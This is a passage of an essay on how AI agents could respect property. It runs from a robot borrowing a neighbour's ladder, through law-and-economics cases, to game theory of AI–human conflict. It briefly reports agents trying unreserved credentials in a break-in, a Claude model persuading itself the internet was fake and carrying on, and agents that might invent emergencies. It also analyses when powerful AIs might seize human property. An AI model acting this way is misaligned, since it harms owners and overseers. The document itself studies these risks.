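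He thinks a libertarian theory like Nozick's may avoid some of these problems. It is based on ownership, including people's ownership of themselves, and forbids using people or their things without consent. Bringing a child into the world doesn't obviously use the child in a forbidden way. But a machine could respect everyone's property rights and still leave people with nothing. As D'Alessandro points out, it might lawfully acquire a large share of the resources that civilisation depends on, then refuse to sell them at prices people can afford. Ana's robot could do the same on a small scale by buying every ladder in the street and keeping them all.

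Nozick's answer to monopolies of this kind was that nobody may take over the only waterhole in a desert and charge what he likes, because acquiring a thing must not leave others worse off than if it had stayed free for all to use. A machine could include this condition among its limits. It would then have to check more than whether each seller had agreed, because a purchase that is harmless on its own may, combined with earlier ones, leave everyone else without water.

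## When may an agent take first and pay afterwards?

A penalty lowers the robot's score but gives Ben nothing. Suppose the robot pays him instead. It takes the ladder while he is away, finishes the roof, puts the ladder back and leaves 5 units of Ana's money under his door, exactly enough to cover the wear. (From here on, a unit is a unit of money.) Ana is 25 units better off and Ben seems no worse off, so it is harder to say what he could complain about.

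Lawyers discuss such cases in terms from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). The paper separates who is entitled to a thing from how the law protects that entitlement, and it describes three kinds of protection.

Under a property rule, Ben must agree to a price before the robot takes the ladder. He may refuse 5 units, or even 500. Under a liability rule, the robot may take the ladder without his agreement if it pays a value set by a court or other public body. If that value is 5, the robot pays 5, even if Ben would have asked for 12. Under a rule of inalienability, Ben can't lend the ladder even if he wants to. A safety law might forbid anyone to lend a ladder with a cracked rung. Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons for such rules. A deal may harm outsiders who are too numerous to pay the parties not to make it, people may want protection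 from their own weak moments, or lawmakers may think they know better than the parties.

The same thing often has different protection in different situations. The robot may need Ben's consent to take his ladder on an ordinary afternoon, while the fire brigade may take it and pay afterwards, and nobody may rely on his consent if he is drunk when he gives it. A title record that lists the ladder as Ben's is therefore not enough, because the robot also has to determine which protection currently applies.

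### Coase's cattle

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase made an argument that seems to reduce the importance of ownership. He pointed out that harm between neighbours runs both ways. Stray cattle destroy a farmer's crops, but keeping fewer cattle means less meat. In his example, a rancher's third steer destroys crops worth $3. If the rancher has to pay for damage, keeping that steer costs him $3. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two, and he gives up that money by keeping the third. Either way, he keeps it only if it brings in more than $3 above its other costs, so the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

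This assumes that bargaining costs nothing. Under the same assumption, suppose a day with the ladder is worth 30 units to Ana. It is worth 5 to Ben in an ordinary week and 40 when his gutters are overflowing.

| | If Ben owns the ladder | If Ana owns the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | Ana pays him between 5 and 30 and uses it | Ana uses it, since Ben would offer at most 5 |
| Overflowing gutters | Ben uses it, since Ana would offer at most 30 | Ben pays her between 30 and 40 and uses it |

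In each row, the ladder goes to the person who values it most, whoever owns it. But "values" here means "would pay for", and Calabresi and Melamed add that what people will pay depends on how rich they are. If Ana has only 3 units in the bank and can't borrow, she can't buy a day with Ben's ladder, however badly her roof leaks. If the ladder were hers, she wouldn't give up the day for 5. So ownership can change who uses the ladder, even when bargaining is free.

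A right also has to belong to someone before anyone can buy it. Calabresi and Melamed list four arrangements for pollution, which also fit the robot's hammering. In the first, Ben may forbid the hammering unless Ana buys his consent. In the second, Ana may hammer but must pay Ben for his lost peace at an official rate. In the third, she may hammer as she likes unless Ben pays her an agreed price to stop. In the fourth, Ben may stop her if he pays an official rate for the delay. Legal writers had overlooked the fourth, which could suit a noisy trade that was there before the houses.

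### What it costs to ask

Coase called the assumption that bargaining costs nothing very unrealistic. People have to find out whom to deal with, tell them what they want, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. They will do this only if the gain is larger than the cost. Moving the ladder from Ben to Ana for an ordinary day gains 25 units. If all the steps together cost 26, nobody bargains and the ladder stays in Ben's shed, so it matters a great deal who owns it.

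The main economic argument for liability rules is that they let things change hands when bargaining costs are high. As *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains, a person who values a thing more than its owner does can take it without consent and pay damages, so it goes to the same person who would have got it in a free bargain.

This argument is weaker for software agents. A machine can look up an owner, send a message, draft a licence and log the ladder's return with almost no effort. If asking Ben uses up 1 unit, 24 of the 25 are left. Calabresi and Melamed compare a thief with a careless driver. The driver can't negotiate in advance because he doesn't know whom he will hit, but the thief could have made an offer because he knows what he will take and from whom. A robot that has planned a job around Ben's ladder is in the thief's position, and because it can ask so easily, it has less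 excuse than a person in a hurry.

Even when requests are easy to send, Ben still has to answer them. If fifty robots a day each send him a request that takes a minute to answer, he spends fifty minutes a day replying. He could avoid this by publishing standing terms, such as 6 units a day and no use in the rain. A robot could then pay and take the ladder without asking him. It would get the ladder almost as quickly as under a liability rule, but this is still a property rule because Ben set the price and can withdraw the offer.

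Some bargains fail even when communication is fast. In one of Calabresi and Melamed's examples, a town wants to turn a tract called Guidacres into a park. A thousand people each own a parcel that they value at $8,000, for a total of $8 million. The town's 100,000 residents would pay $100 each, for a total of $10 million, so everyone could gain. But each owner can hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, and if enough of them ask for more than $10,000, the park won't be built. Residents can also spoil the deal by claiming not to want the park and hoping that others will pay. Owners would hide their true prices from a machine as they would from a person. An authority can get the park built by valuing the land and taxing the residents.

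### Paying the wrong price

Official prices can be wrong. Calabresi and Melamed imagine an owner who says his land is worth $12,000 to him when his neighbours have sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing, or he may love the place, and a court can't easily tell which.

Suppose ten neighbours have ladders that look the same, and Ana's robot needs to use each of them once. Each use is worth 30 units to Ana. Nine of the owners would each lose 5 units. The tenth owner would lose 60, because her late father made the ladder and she can't bear to see it on a building site. If the robot takes all ten and pays 5 each time, the total benefit is 10 × 30 − 9 × 5 − 60 = 195 units. If it asks first, nine owners agree and one refuses, so the total is 9 × 25 = 225, minus the cost of asking ten times. Asking is better whenever a request costs less than 3 units. The robot can't learn the tenth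 owner's loss from second-hand ladder prices, because they don't reflect what the ladder means to her.

Even an accurate payment leaves Ben with less than he had. In a bargain he might have got 15 units for the day, but an official price of 5 gives the whole gain to Ana. He also can't count on finding the ladder in his shed, because anyone else with 5 units may take it. Ana's robot has the same problem, since a stranger could pay and carry off the ladder while the robot is on the roof. If liability rules alone protected property, owners would have no right to refuse a sale.

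Calabresi and Melamed reach a similar point by answering a question law students ask: why not simply charge a robber the value of what he took? One reason to charge more is that the police don't catch every robber, but Calabresi and Melamed would charge more than the damage even if the police did. A thief's willingness to pay an official estimate doesn't show that he values the thing more than its owner does. They would add an "undefinable kicker" to the charge to stop people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever they like.

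A robot that takes the ladder and leaves 5 units under the door is doing this, but it is also setting the price itself, which no liability rule allows.

### Two docks and a cabin

Courts let people take first in emergencies. On 13 November 1904, according to Sylvester Ploof, a sudden storm on Lake Champlain endangered his sloop, with his wife and two children on board. He tied up at a dock on Henry Putnam's island. Putnam's servant cast the boat off, and the storm drove it ashore, wrecking it and injuring the family. Putnam argued that this story gave Ploof no case even if it was true. Judge Munson (1908), writing for the Supreme Court of Vermont in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam*, disagreed. He held that necessity justified the mooring, so Ploof could sue over the casting off. A jury later found for Ploof, and the same court upheld the verdict in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry Putnam*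 (1910).

The Supreme Court of Minnesota considered payment in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). The steamship *Reynolds* had just unloaded at a dock in Duluth when the wind reached fifty miles an hour. No tug would come out, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves repeatedly threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 in damage. The court found that the crew had behaved prudently but that the shipowner still had to pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. If the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock, the owner would have owed nothing. Two judges dissented, arguing that the damage was an unavoidable accident and that a dock owner who agrees to let ships moor takes that risk.

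Joel Feinberg's lecture *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977) uses a similar case to show that a person can be justified in overriding a right that still exists. A hiker caught in the mountains by an unexpected blizzard breaks into a locked, empty cabin, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought that the hiker does nothing wrong but owes the owner for the damage. If the storm had cancelled the owner's rights, it would be hard to explain why the hiker owes anything.

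The break-in is acceptable because of the emergency, not because the hiker pays. Without a blizzard, even a hiker with plenty of money has to stay outside. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the emergency turns a property rule into a liability rule until the danger has passed.

Not every rescuer has to pay. In the seventeenth-century *Mouse's Case*, which Munson cites, a storm threatened to sink a barge with 47 passengers, and one of them threw another's casket overboard. The court held that this was lawful and that everyone had to bear their own loss, unless the ferryman had overloaded the barge, which would make him liable. The Minnesota court noted that nothing belonging to the dock's owners had put the ship in danger. The casket's weight, however, was part of what threatened the barge, which may explain why the passenger who threw it overboard didn't have to pay. Ben's ladder, like the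 dock, didn't cause the danger, so Ana should pay.

### A rule for emergencies

An earlier sketch of the ladder rule in code had an exception that let everybody use everything while a life was at risk. The cases suggest something narrower. The robot may take a thing without consent if all of these hold:

- A sudden danger threatens a person, or property worth far more than the owner of the thing stands to lose.
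- Nothing that the robot is already free to use would do the job.
- It can't reach the owner in time.
- It takes only what the danger requires, and stops when the danger is over.

Afterwards it returns the thing and tells the owner what happened, and Ana pays for any loss at a value that somebody else sets.

The rule needs two adjustments. First, a refusal shouldn't bind the robot when a life is at stake. Putnam's servant was there and clearly didn't want the sloop at the dock, but that gave him no right to cast it off. Similarly, if Ana is hanging from the gutter and her robot has put Ben's ladder under her, a robot that guards Ben's garden may not pull it away. Second, the robot shouldn't benefit from an emergency it caused. If it strips the tiles off Ana's roof when rain is forecast, it may not take the ladder to save her carpets. But if it carelessly knocks Ana off the roof, it should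 still use the ladder to reach her, and blame can be settled afterwards.

Under this rule, heavy rain alone doesn't allow the robot to finish the roof, even if doing so is worth 200 units. If the storm is sudden and Ben can't be reached, the robot may use the ladder to fasten a tarpaulin over the hole, and then it puts the ladder back.

This exception is weak because the robot itself decides whether there is an emergency. Suppose real emergencies occur on one working day in a thousand, and the robot mistakes an ordinary day for an emergency one time in a hundred. Over a thousand days, it will take things about eleven times, but only once in a real emergency. The errors may also be biased, because an agent that needs the ladder for its task has a reason to see danger. One of the Claude models had a similar reason when it convinced itself that the real internet was fake and kept going. An agent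 with a strong enough drive to finish may even treat a failing task as an emergency.

Making Ana pay doesn't solve this, because a false alarm still yields 30 − 5 = 25 units. A designer could add a fine of 50 whenever a reviewer finds that there was no emergency. The fine would make false alarms unprofitable if the reviewer caught enough of them, but it could also make the robot hesitate while Ana is hanging from the gutter.

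It would be better to give the robot no credit for any roof work it does with a ladder it took in an emergency, so that it gains nothing by pretending there is one. The designer can also make the exception depend on something other people can check, such as an open call to the emergency services. Neither measure prevents honest mistakes. Ten needless borrowings in a thousand days may be tolerable for ladders if the owners are told about each one, but the same error rate would be far too high for an agent that can enter hospital computers.

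### Uses that nobody listed

Most unclear cases will be less dramatic. Suppose Ben said, "Take the ladder for the roof." On Saturday the robot works out that the ladder, laid flat between two trestles, would make a good platform for painting Ana's window frames, a use Ben neither allowed nor forbade.

The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory of ownership on gaps like this one. People can't write a contract that covers every situation, so someone must have the authority to decide in the situations it leaves out. This authority is called residual control rights, and the owner of a thing holds it. Under the theory, the owner should be roughly the person whose decisions in those situations matter most to the thing's joint value.

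Suppose Ben could varnish the ladder for 6 units and add 10 to its value, and Ana could fit a roof bracket for 6 and add 8. They can't contract for either improvement in advance. An owner keeps the full value of their own improvement, but a non-owner has to bargain for a share afterwards and gets half. If Ben owns the ladder, he varnishes it and gains 4, but Ana doesn't fit the bracket because she would get back only 4 of her 6. If Ana owns it, she fits the bracket and gains 2, but Ben doesn't varnish it because he would get back only 5 of his 6. The total gain is therefore 2 units higher when Ben owns the ladder.

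The robot doesn't have to work out who should own the ladder, but it can use the theory's account of what owning it means:

`if the licence covers the use, go ahead; if it does not, the decision is Ben's`

Under this default, silence never counts as permission. One agent in the July break-in treated credentials as free to try if its peers hadn't reserved them. The default would have required it to ask the owner of the outside service. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies the idea of residual control to whether a platform or its user decides if an AI agent may operate the user's account.

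A robot that followed the default literally would exhaust its lenders with questions. It would call Ben to ask whether it may wipe mud off the rungs or lean the ladder against a tree for a minute. Human borrowers don't do this, because they understand a lot that the owner didn't say.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) treat this unspoken part as central in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They compare a designer's reward function for an AI to a contract. Neither can cover everything, for similar reasons: people fail to foresee situations, thinking them through takes effort, and some things are hard to describe or check. They therefore treat badly specified rewards as routine and ask what economists and lawyers have learned about handling incomplete contracts.

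One lesson from economics is that when one part of a job is easy to measure and another isn't, a strong reward for the first can ruin the second. Teachers who earn more for high test scores, for example, may neglect everything else. The speed of Ana's robot in fixing the roof is much easier to measure than its consideration for the neighbours, so its designer may do well to reward speed less. Another lesson is to "sell the firm to the agent", which for an AI means rewarding it for the wider results of its work as well as for the task. A photo-tagging system's reward might depend on the whole social network's reputation, for example. Ana's robot would then have a reason to protect her reputation with the neighbours. But Ben, who owns the ladder, would benefit less than Ana, because his interests would count only as far as they affected hers.

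Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put more weight on what comes from law. In their main example, a worker earns money for each box she carries across a room, and her contract doesn't mention the vase that now stands in the way. She walks around it. A robot rewarded the same way knocks it over. Courts and custom supply implied terms to the worker's contract, and she can work out how they apply to the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need similar support from outside the reward function. They consider loading a community's norms into the machine as hopeless as writing a complete contract. For example, people would accept a broken vase if the boxes held urgent medical supplies, unless the vase was sacred to the patients. They instead want machines that can consult the norms of the place where they are working.

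This was a research agenda rather than a working system. The vase is also an easier case than the ladder in one respect, because the worker and her employer have a contract whose gaps implied terms can fill. Ben may never have agreed to anything, in which case the robot has no licence to interpret. If he has agreed, implied terms make the default usable. The loan of the ladder includes permission to wipe off mud, but probably not to turn the ladder into a painting platform, so the robot should ask before doing that.

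The worker also has reasons to follow the implied term once she has worked it out. If she breaks the vase, she may lose her job, feel ashamed or have to pay for it. A robot could work out the same term and have none of these reasons to follow it.

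## Would a rational agent respect property without being built to?

A machine that wasn't built to respect property might still have its own reasons to do so. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that property began with self-interest. People noticed that they were better off leaving others' goods alone as long as others left theirs alone, and the habit spread without anyone making promises. Hume compared them to two men rowing a boat, who keep the same stroke although they never agreed on one. Such a convention is a pattern of behaviour that each party has reason to keep to as long as the others do. If property is only a convention, a designer could perhaps leave it out of the robot's utility function and expect the robot to respect it anyway.

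The economist Robert Sugden describes an unwritten rule about driftwood in a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast. Whoever came first to a stretch of shore after a high tide could gather the wood into piles, and putting two stones on top of a pile made it his. If he hadn't carried it off after two more high tides, anyone could take it.

### Hawks, Doves and owners

The biologist John Maynard Smith used game theory to show how a rule like this can last even among animals, which can't discuss it. Two animals meet over something worth 4 units to either. A Hawk always fights for it. A Dove gives way to a fighter and shares with anyone else. A fight leaves the loser 10 units worse off, and each side wins half the time, so two Hawks average (4 − 10)/2 = −3 each. Maynard Smith added a strategy called Bourgeois: fight if you are the owner and yield if you are not. Each animal is the owner in half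 its meetings.

| Average result for | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | −1.5 | 3 | 2 |

The last column shows why the rule lasts. Two Bourgeois animals never fight, and each gets the 4 units half the time, for an average of 2. A Hawk among them keeps what it owns but has to fight for everything else, so it averages (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5. A Dove gets nothing as an intruder and has to share as an owner, so it averages 1. No animal gains by switching. Without any rule about owners, the population would settle at 40 per cent Hawks, and every animal would average only 1.2.

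The opposite rule, "fight if you are the intruder, yield if you are the owner", is just as stable with the same payoffs. So is any rule based on a difference that both sides can see. Sugden thought that people settle on possession because it is easy to notice. In 2001, Felix Flentge, Daniel Polani and Thomas Uthmann simulated how possession norms emerge, treating norms as memes that agents copy from one another.

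A convention can be hard to distinguish from a difference in strength. In the 1970s the biologist Nick Davies found that a male speckled wood butterfly already sitting in a patch of sunlight always kept it when another male arrived, which looked like the Bourgeois rule. Other researchers later suggested that the resident wins because the sun has warmed him.

### When one side always wins

An intruder has reason to follow the convention only if it expects to lose more than it gains by fighting. If it wins with probability *p*, its expected payoff from a fight is 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 10/14, or about 71 per cent. An intruder that always wins, but uses up 1 unit fighting, gains 4 − 1 = 3 by taking the thing and 0 by yielding, so it has no reason to yield.

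In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak ever to make anyone feel their resentment. He thought that people ought to treat these creatures gently but would not be bound by justice towards them, and that the creatures could own nothing. If AIs become much more powerful than people, the same reasoning implies that AIs would not be bound by justice towards people, and that people could own nothing.

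In the game, the owner is always there to fight. But Ben is away, so Ana's robot can take his ladder without meeting anyone, however strong Ben is. The convention protects the ladder only if somebody acts on his behalf.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubted Hanson's proposal to rely on law but partly changed her mind. She came to think that law might protect property even among machines far stronger than people. Her argument assumes a large group of agents, none of them stronger than all the others combined. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants, and the fighting leaves the group as a whole worse off. Under law, nearly everyone commits to siding with the victim. Agents that want to rob the humans then have to recruit a majority before anyone reports them, and the risk of exposure grows with each agent they approach.

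If AIs succeed in robbing people, each AI then belongs to a smaller group that has already robbed a minority, and it could be robbed next. Suppose an AI owns 98 units and its share of everything people own would be 2 more. The robbery makes it worse off if it raises the AI's chance of later losing everything by more than 2 percentage points.

Neither reason depends on kindness. Grace allowed that compassion and conformity may partly explain why people respect property, and that this is hard to test because even sociopaths live in societies where most people have empathy. She thought that criminals and hated minorities usually fare much better than they would without law, but said she hadn't looked into it extensively.

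Her argument fails if one agent is stronger than everyone else combined. She also worried about any obvious dividing line between robots and people, because each robot could then expect the others to join in robbing people without asking them first. Such a robbery would also look like a special case, so it would alarm the robots less. She therefore preferred a wide mixture of robots and human–machine combinations, all under one law.

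### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look to trade for a reason a rational agent might respect property. They model people and AIs as two players, each of which can attack or ignore the other. A successful attack by people shuts down or retrains the AIs, while a successful attack by the AIs permanently prevents people from pursuing their goals.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
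|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People ignore | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes both sides into it. A developer owns its AI and has good reason to shut it down if their goals differ, which gives the AI a reason to resist. A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because after a serious breach there might be no court left to enforce it.

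However, courts can enforce small contracts. The paper therefore proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. In its model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful attack.

This total gives later exchanges the same weight as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but that is true only if the discount per exchange is below 0.06 per cent. If each exchange counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.01 = 300, and attacking is better. A discount that small may be realistic if the two sides trade many times a day.

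Trust is a further problem, because neither side wants to be trading when the other attacks. If trade is worth 5,001 to a side, it does better by trading only if it is about 99.9 per cent sure that the other will trade too. If it expects 10,000 exchanges, worth 30,000, it needs to be only about 4 per cent sure. According to the paper, mutual attack remains a possible outcome, but granting AIs these rights would help by showing them that people intend to trade.

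People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Doing her own tax return would take half an hour and lose her $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI that is short of computer chips might similarly pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better itself. An AI that is short of energy would have no such reason to hire people, because they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

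They limit their argument to AIs of "moderate" power, which would risk losses in a war, though they think only an extremely powerful AI would have no reason for peace. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. But Hindus and Muslims don't differ in ability the way people and advanced AIs might.

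Peace can also leave people with much less than they own now. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. But if the AIs were 95 per cent likely to win, they would expect 76 per cent from a war and people would expect 4. A peaceful settlement would then leave people with between 4 and 24 per cent, even if they had owned most things beforehand.

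### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi drops the assumption that AIs will want to buy human labour. He argues that AIs with their own property would respect human property even if people lived entirely on rents and dividends, because they would fear the precedent set by taking it. He compares people's position with Alaska's. Alaska has about $1 trillion of wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. He also cites the collapse of the Russian economy after the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and seized crops between 1918 and 1921, though Russia was also in a civil war at the time.

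In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan questioned the comparison because Alaskans do useful work and other Americans can easily imagine being in their position. If humans produced nothing, he argued, AIs could exclude everyone who produced nothing from property rights, and the AIs that still worked would have little to fear. Assadi replied that better AIs might eventually make those AIs obsolete too. They would then be living on their savings, like the humans, so a rule that the useless lose their property would also threaten them.

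This reply depends on AI continuing to improve long after it has overtaken people. Filan therefore asked about a group of top AIs that did 60 per cent of the work and would never become obsolete. Assadi thought that the weaker AIs, which did the rest, might refuse to work for the same wages once they had seen what happened to people. But unlike the 49 states, the top AIs would be tempted to seize the weaker AIs' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first. Neither claimed to know how easy that would be.

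Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI rapidly outgrows everyone else, since no other powerful agent would be left to learn from the precedent. When he last revised the essay, in January 2026, he put the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent. The argument also fails if AIs can coordinate perfectly, because property would then have no coordination problems to solve. He doubts that they can, because they would still have secrets from one another and trouble binding their future selves, and even a machine they built together to enforce a treaty might contain a back door.

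### A property system without people

AIs could also coordinate well enough to respect each other's property but not people's. Suppose that in the Hawk–Dove game, the owner keeps the thing when two AIs meet, but the AI always gets it when an AI meets a person. A person who expects the AI to fight gets 0 by yielding and an average of −3 by fighting, even if the two are equally strong. Nobody gains by deviating, so this convention is as stable as one that covers everybody.

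People already have a system of this kind, in which they respect one another's land but not the claims of the animals living on it. Defenders of the precedent argument point out that people respect the property of pensioners, who no longer work. But workers expect to grow old, and many have parents they care about. An AI may expect to become obsolete, but it will never become human. Other AIs would have reason to worry about a seizure of human property if they saw it as an attack on the obsolete, but they might not worry if they saw it as an attack on humans.

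Assadi answers that the AIs would have grown up inside the human system. Amazon is far better organised than an ice cream seller on a beach, but it doesn't seize the seller's stock. He contrasts this with nineteenth-century Tasmania, where a much more powerful society suddenly met one with which it shared no legal system, and took everything. If many kinds of AI join the economy gradually and work in mixed organisations with people, he expects existing titles to carry over. He also thinks that denying AIs rights would make "AIs against humans" a more obvious division.

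This argument is persuasive for a slow transition, during which attacking human property would also mean attacking the AIs' business partners. It is much less persuasive once AIs no longer need those partners. The ice-cream seller can also call the police, who are independent of Amazon.

There may also be fewer independent AIs than these arguments assume. Thousands of copies of one model could share the same goals and so have little reason to fear one another. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in respected possession mainly among themselves, but they owned nothing that a bad precedent could threaten, so their behaviour doesn't test Assadi's proposal.

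If property titles depend on acceptance, as Searle thought, an AI that didn't accept the institution of property would treat the deed to Ben's house only as evidence of what the police might do. Even AIs that did accept it could leave people poor without stealing anything, by persuading them to sign bad contracts or by lobbying for laws that favour AIs.

### Respect that pays and built-in respect

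The arguments from convention, law, trade and precedent give an agent reasons to respect property only as long as doing so serves its other goals. Hume's "sensible knave" keeps to the rules in general but breaks them whenever he can gain by it without damaging the system. Ana's robot could do the same. If it borrows the ladder once and puts it back before Ben comes home, nobody loses trust in property or refuses to trade with Ana. The same is true of more serious thefts, if the robot can hide them.

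An agent with respect for property built into its goals or limits leaves the ladder alone even when nobody would find out or could stop it. Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues propose training AIs to be internally motivated to follow the law. Salib and Goldstein distinguish this from their own approach, in which the law would influence AIs from outside, by making those that break it lose money or freedoms.

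A formal definition of ownership is mainly useful for robots built to respect property. Such a robot has to work out who really owns a ladder, so it needs an account of what makes someone the owner. A robot that respects property only when doing so benefits it has to predict how others will react. If the whole street wrongly believed that the ladder was Ana's, this robot would treat it exactly as if it were. A definition can still indirectly support a convention of respecting property among self-interested agents, because they have to agree on what counts as theft to punish it together. It can also make it harder to exclude people from the convention if it explicitly recognises them as possible owners.

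However, in the unequal version of the game, a strong robot built to always yield to owners gives up 3 units at every meeting where a less scrupulous one would take the item. Buyers who choose robots by their results will prefer the less scrupulous kind unless someone penalises taking heavily. A designer who builds in respect for property therefore still has reason to want courts and watchful neighbours.

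The designer also has to make sure the machine knows the local conventions. On Sugden's beach, even a robot that would never knowingly take someone else's property might carry off a pile of driftwood if it didn't know that the two stones on top meant someone had claimed it.

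## Can a machine learn who owns what?

A robot on Sugden's beach might learn what the two stones mean by noticing which piles of driftwood people leave alone. But people leave things alone for many reasons. Suppose the robot sees a man walk around a lawn, though it would be shorter to cross it. He may be keeping off because the grass is wet or because the lawn belongs to somebody else.

### Tastes and constraints

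Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for learning goals from behaviour, looks for a reward function under which someone's observed behaviour scores well. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine is given the reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recommends the inverse method for driving and robotics, where nobody can write down people's preferences by hand. Because demonstrations take people's time, the paper favours choosing to demonstrate the situations that would teach the machine most.

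Suppose that crossing the lawn takes ten steps, going round takes fourteen, and each step subtracts 1 from a route's score. Crossing scores −10 and going round −14, so a reward function that counts only steps wrongly predicts that the man will cross. The robot therefore tries subtracting a further *w* for each step on grass. Crossing now scores −10 − 10*w*, and going round scores higher whenever *w* is above 0.4. If the robot settles on *w* = 1, crossing scores −20 and the robot correctly predicts that he will go round.

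If the robot acts on this reward function, it will avoid Ana's own lawn, where it is free to walk. It will also cross Ben's lawn whenever the way round takes more than 20 steps, because the function penalises crossing instead of forbidding it.

The robot does better if its reward function can also refer to who owns the lawn, but it still can't tell why the man walks round other people's lawns, however often it watches him. He would do so whether he disliked grass or respected the owners. The robot can learn more from what he does at his own lawn. If he would cross it 5 per cent of the time if he disliked grass, and 95 per cent of the time if he only kept off other people's, then a robot that began by considering both explanations equally likely would, after seeing him cross it once, consider respect for owners 19 times as likely as dislike of grass.

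Constraint inference takes people's ordinary goal as known, here getting home in few steps, and looks for prohibitions that explain why they don't take shortcuts. It commonly assumes that people choose each route with probability proportional to *e* raised to the route's score, so they usually but not always take the better one. Someone free to cross the lawn would then go round only about 1.8 per cent of the time. If three people in a row go round, the chance of this without a prohibition is about six in a million, so the robot adds "not across the lawn" to its constraints. It will then keep off the lawn even when the detour is longer. But the method infers only where people don't go, not why, so the robot would have added the same constraint if the lawn were full of thistles.

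Comparing many people helps the robot rule out taste as the reason they avoid the grass, because tastes usually vary more than norms do. If one person in four dislikes grass, the chance that 20 unrelated walkers all do is about one in a trillion. If they all know a norm that each keeps 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all 20 go round is 36 per cent. Thistles would also explain why everyone goes round, since they put everybody off. The robot learns more from how others react when someone does cross, because they may object to a broken norm but have no reason to object to someone walking through thistles.

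Owning a lawn involves more than a norm against crossing it. A park may have a keep-off-the-grass rule that no visitor can waive for another. If Ben owns the lawn, he can cross it as he likes and give others permission to cross. A robot that never sees anyone give permission could learn exactly where not to walk without learning that it could ask for permission.

### How people work out who owns a thing

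Children learn much about who owns what before they start school. *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2026) reviews the psychological research. Ori Friedman and Karen Neary found in 2008 that preschoolers infer ownership from first possession. In later studies, children also considered whose territory a thing was in, who gave others permission to use it and, increasingly with age, what people said about who owned it. By the age of five, they distinguish gifts from thefts when they judge who owns something, which a machine can't do if it looks only at where an object ends up.

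Several cues suggest that Ben owns the ladder: he had it first, it hangs in his shed, Ana asks him before she uses it, and the neighbours call it Ben's. Any of them can be wrong, since he might have hired the ladder, or be storing it for his sister and lending it on her behalf. The cues are useful together because they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way at once.

Labour often conflicts with the other cues. Preschoolers accept that someone who makes a new thing out of another person's material can become its owner. Patricia Kanngiesser and Bruce Hood found in 2014 that adults also consider how valuable the material was and how much value the work added. When several people work on the same thing, one may put in the initial effort and another the most labour. Heintz, Blazsek and Kominsky ran four online experiments with 704 people to find out how much each counts towards ownership.

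Pascal Boyer's "minimalist" model of 2023 may explain why the cues don't add up to a definition. He proposed that intuitions about ownership emerge from interacting mental systems, some for competing over resources and others for cooperating to mutual benefit. If he is right, there may be no single hidden rule for a machine to find in people's judgments. *The recursive nature of ownership intuitions* (2023), a reply to Boyer, adds that seeing someone as the rightful owner of one thing can influence who seems to own the next, and argues that this perpetuates inequality. A machine trained on such judgments could learn the same pattern.

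### A robot that learned from "that's mine"

Researchers had already built software agents that inferred norms, for example from how agents in a group punished one another. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2019), Tan, Brawer and Scassellati knew of no earlier work that had applied norm learning specifically to ownership. They applied it at Yale using Baxter, a two-armed robot that sorts objects on a table.

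Their system links each object to each person with the probability that this person owns it. An object's probabilities can add up to more than one, because people may own things jointly. The system also stores permissions for particular objects, such as "don't throw away this wallet", and general norms. It writes the norms with predicates, which are conditions that an object may or may not meet:

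`forbid trash if ownedBy any`

One norm forbids a robot to throw away anything that belongs to anybody. If the robot is 75 per cent sure that a wallet is Alexis's and knows of no other possible owner, the norm applies to the wallet with a value of 0.75. The robot leaves the wallet alone if that value is above a threshold the user has set, and otherwise throws it away. It treats any action as allowed unless a norm or permission forbids it.

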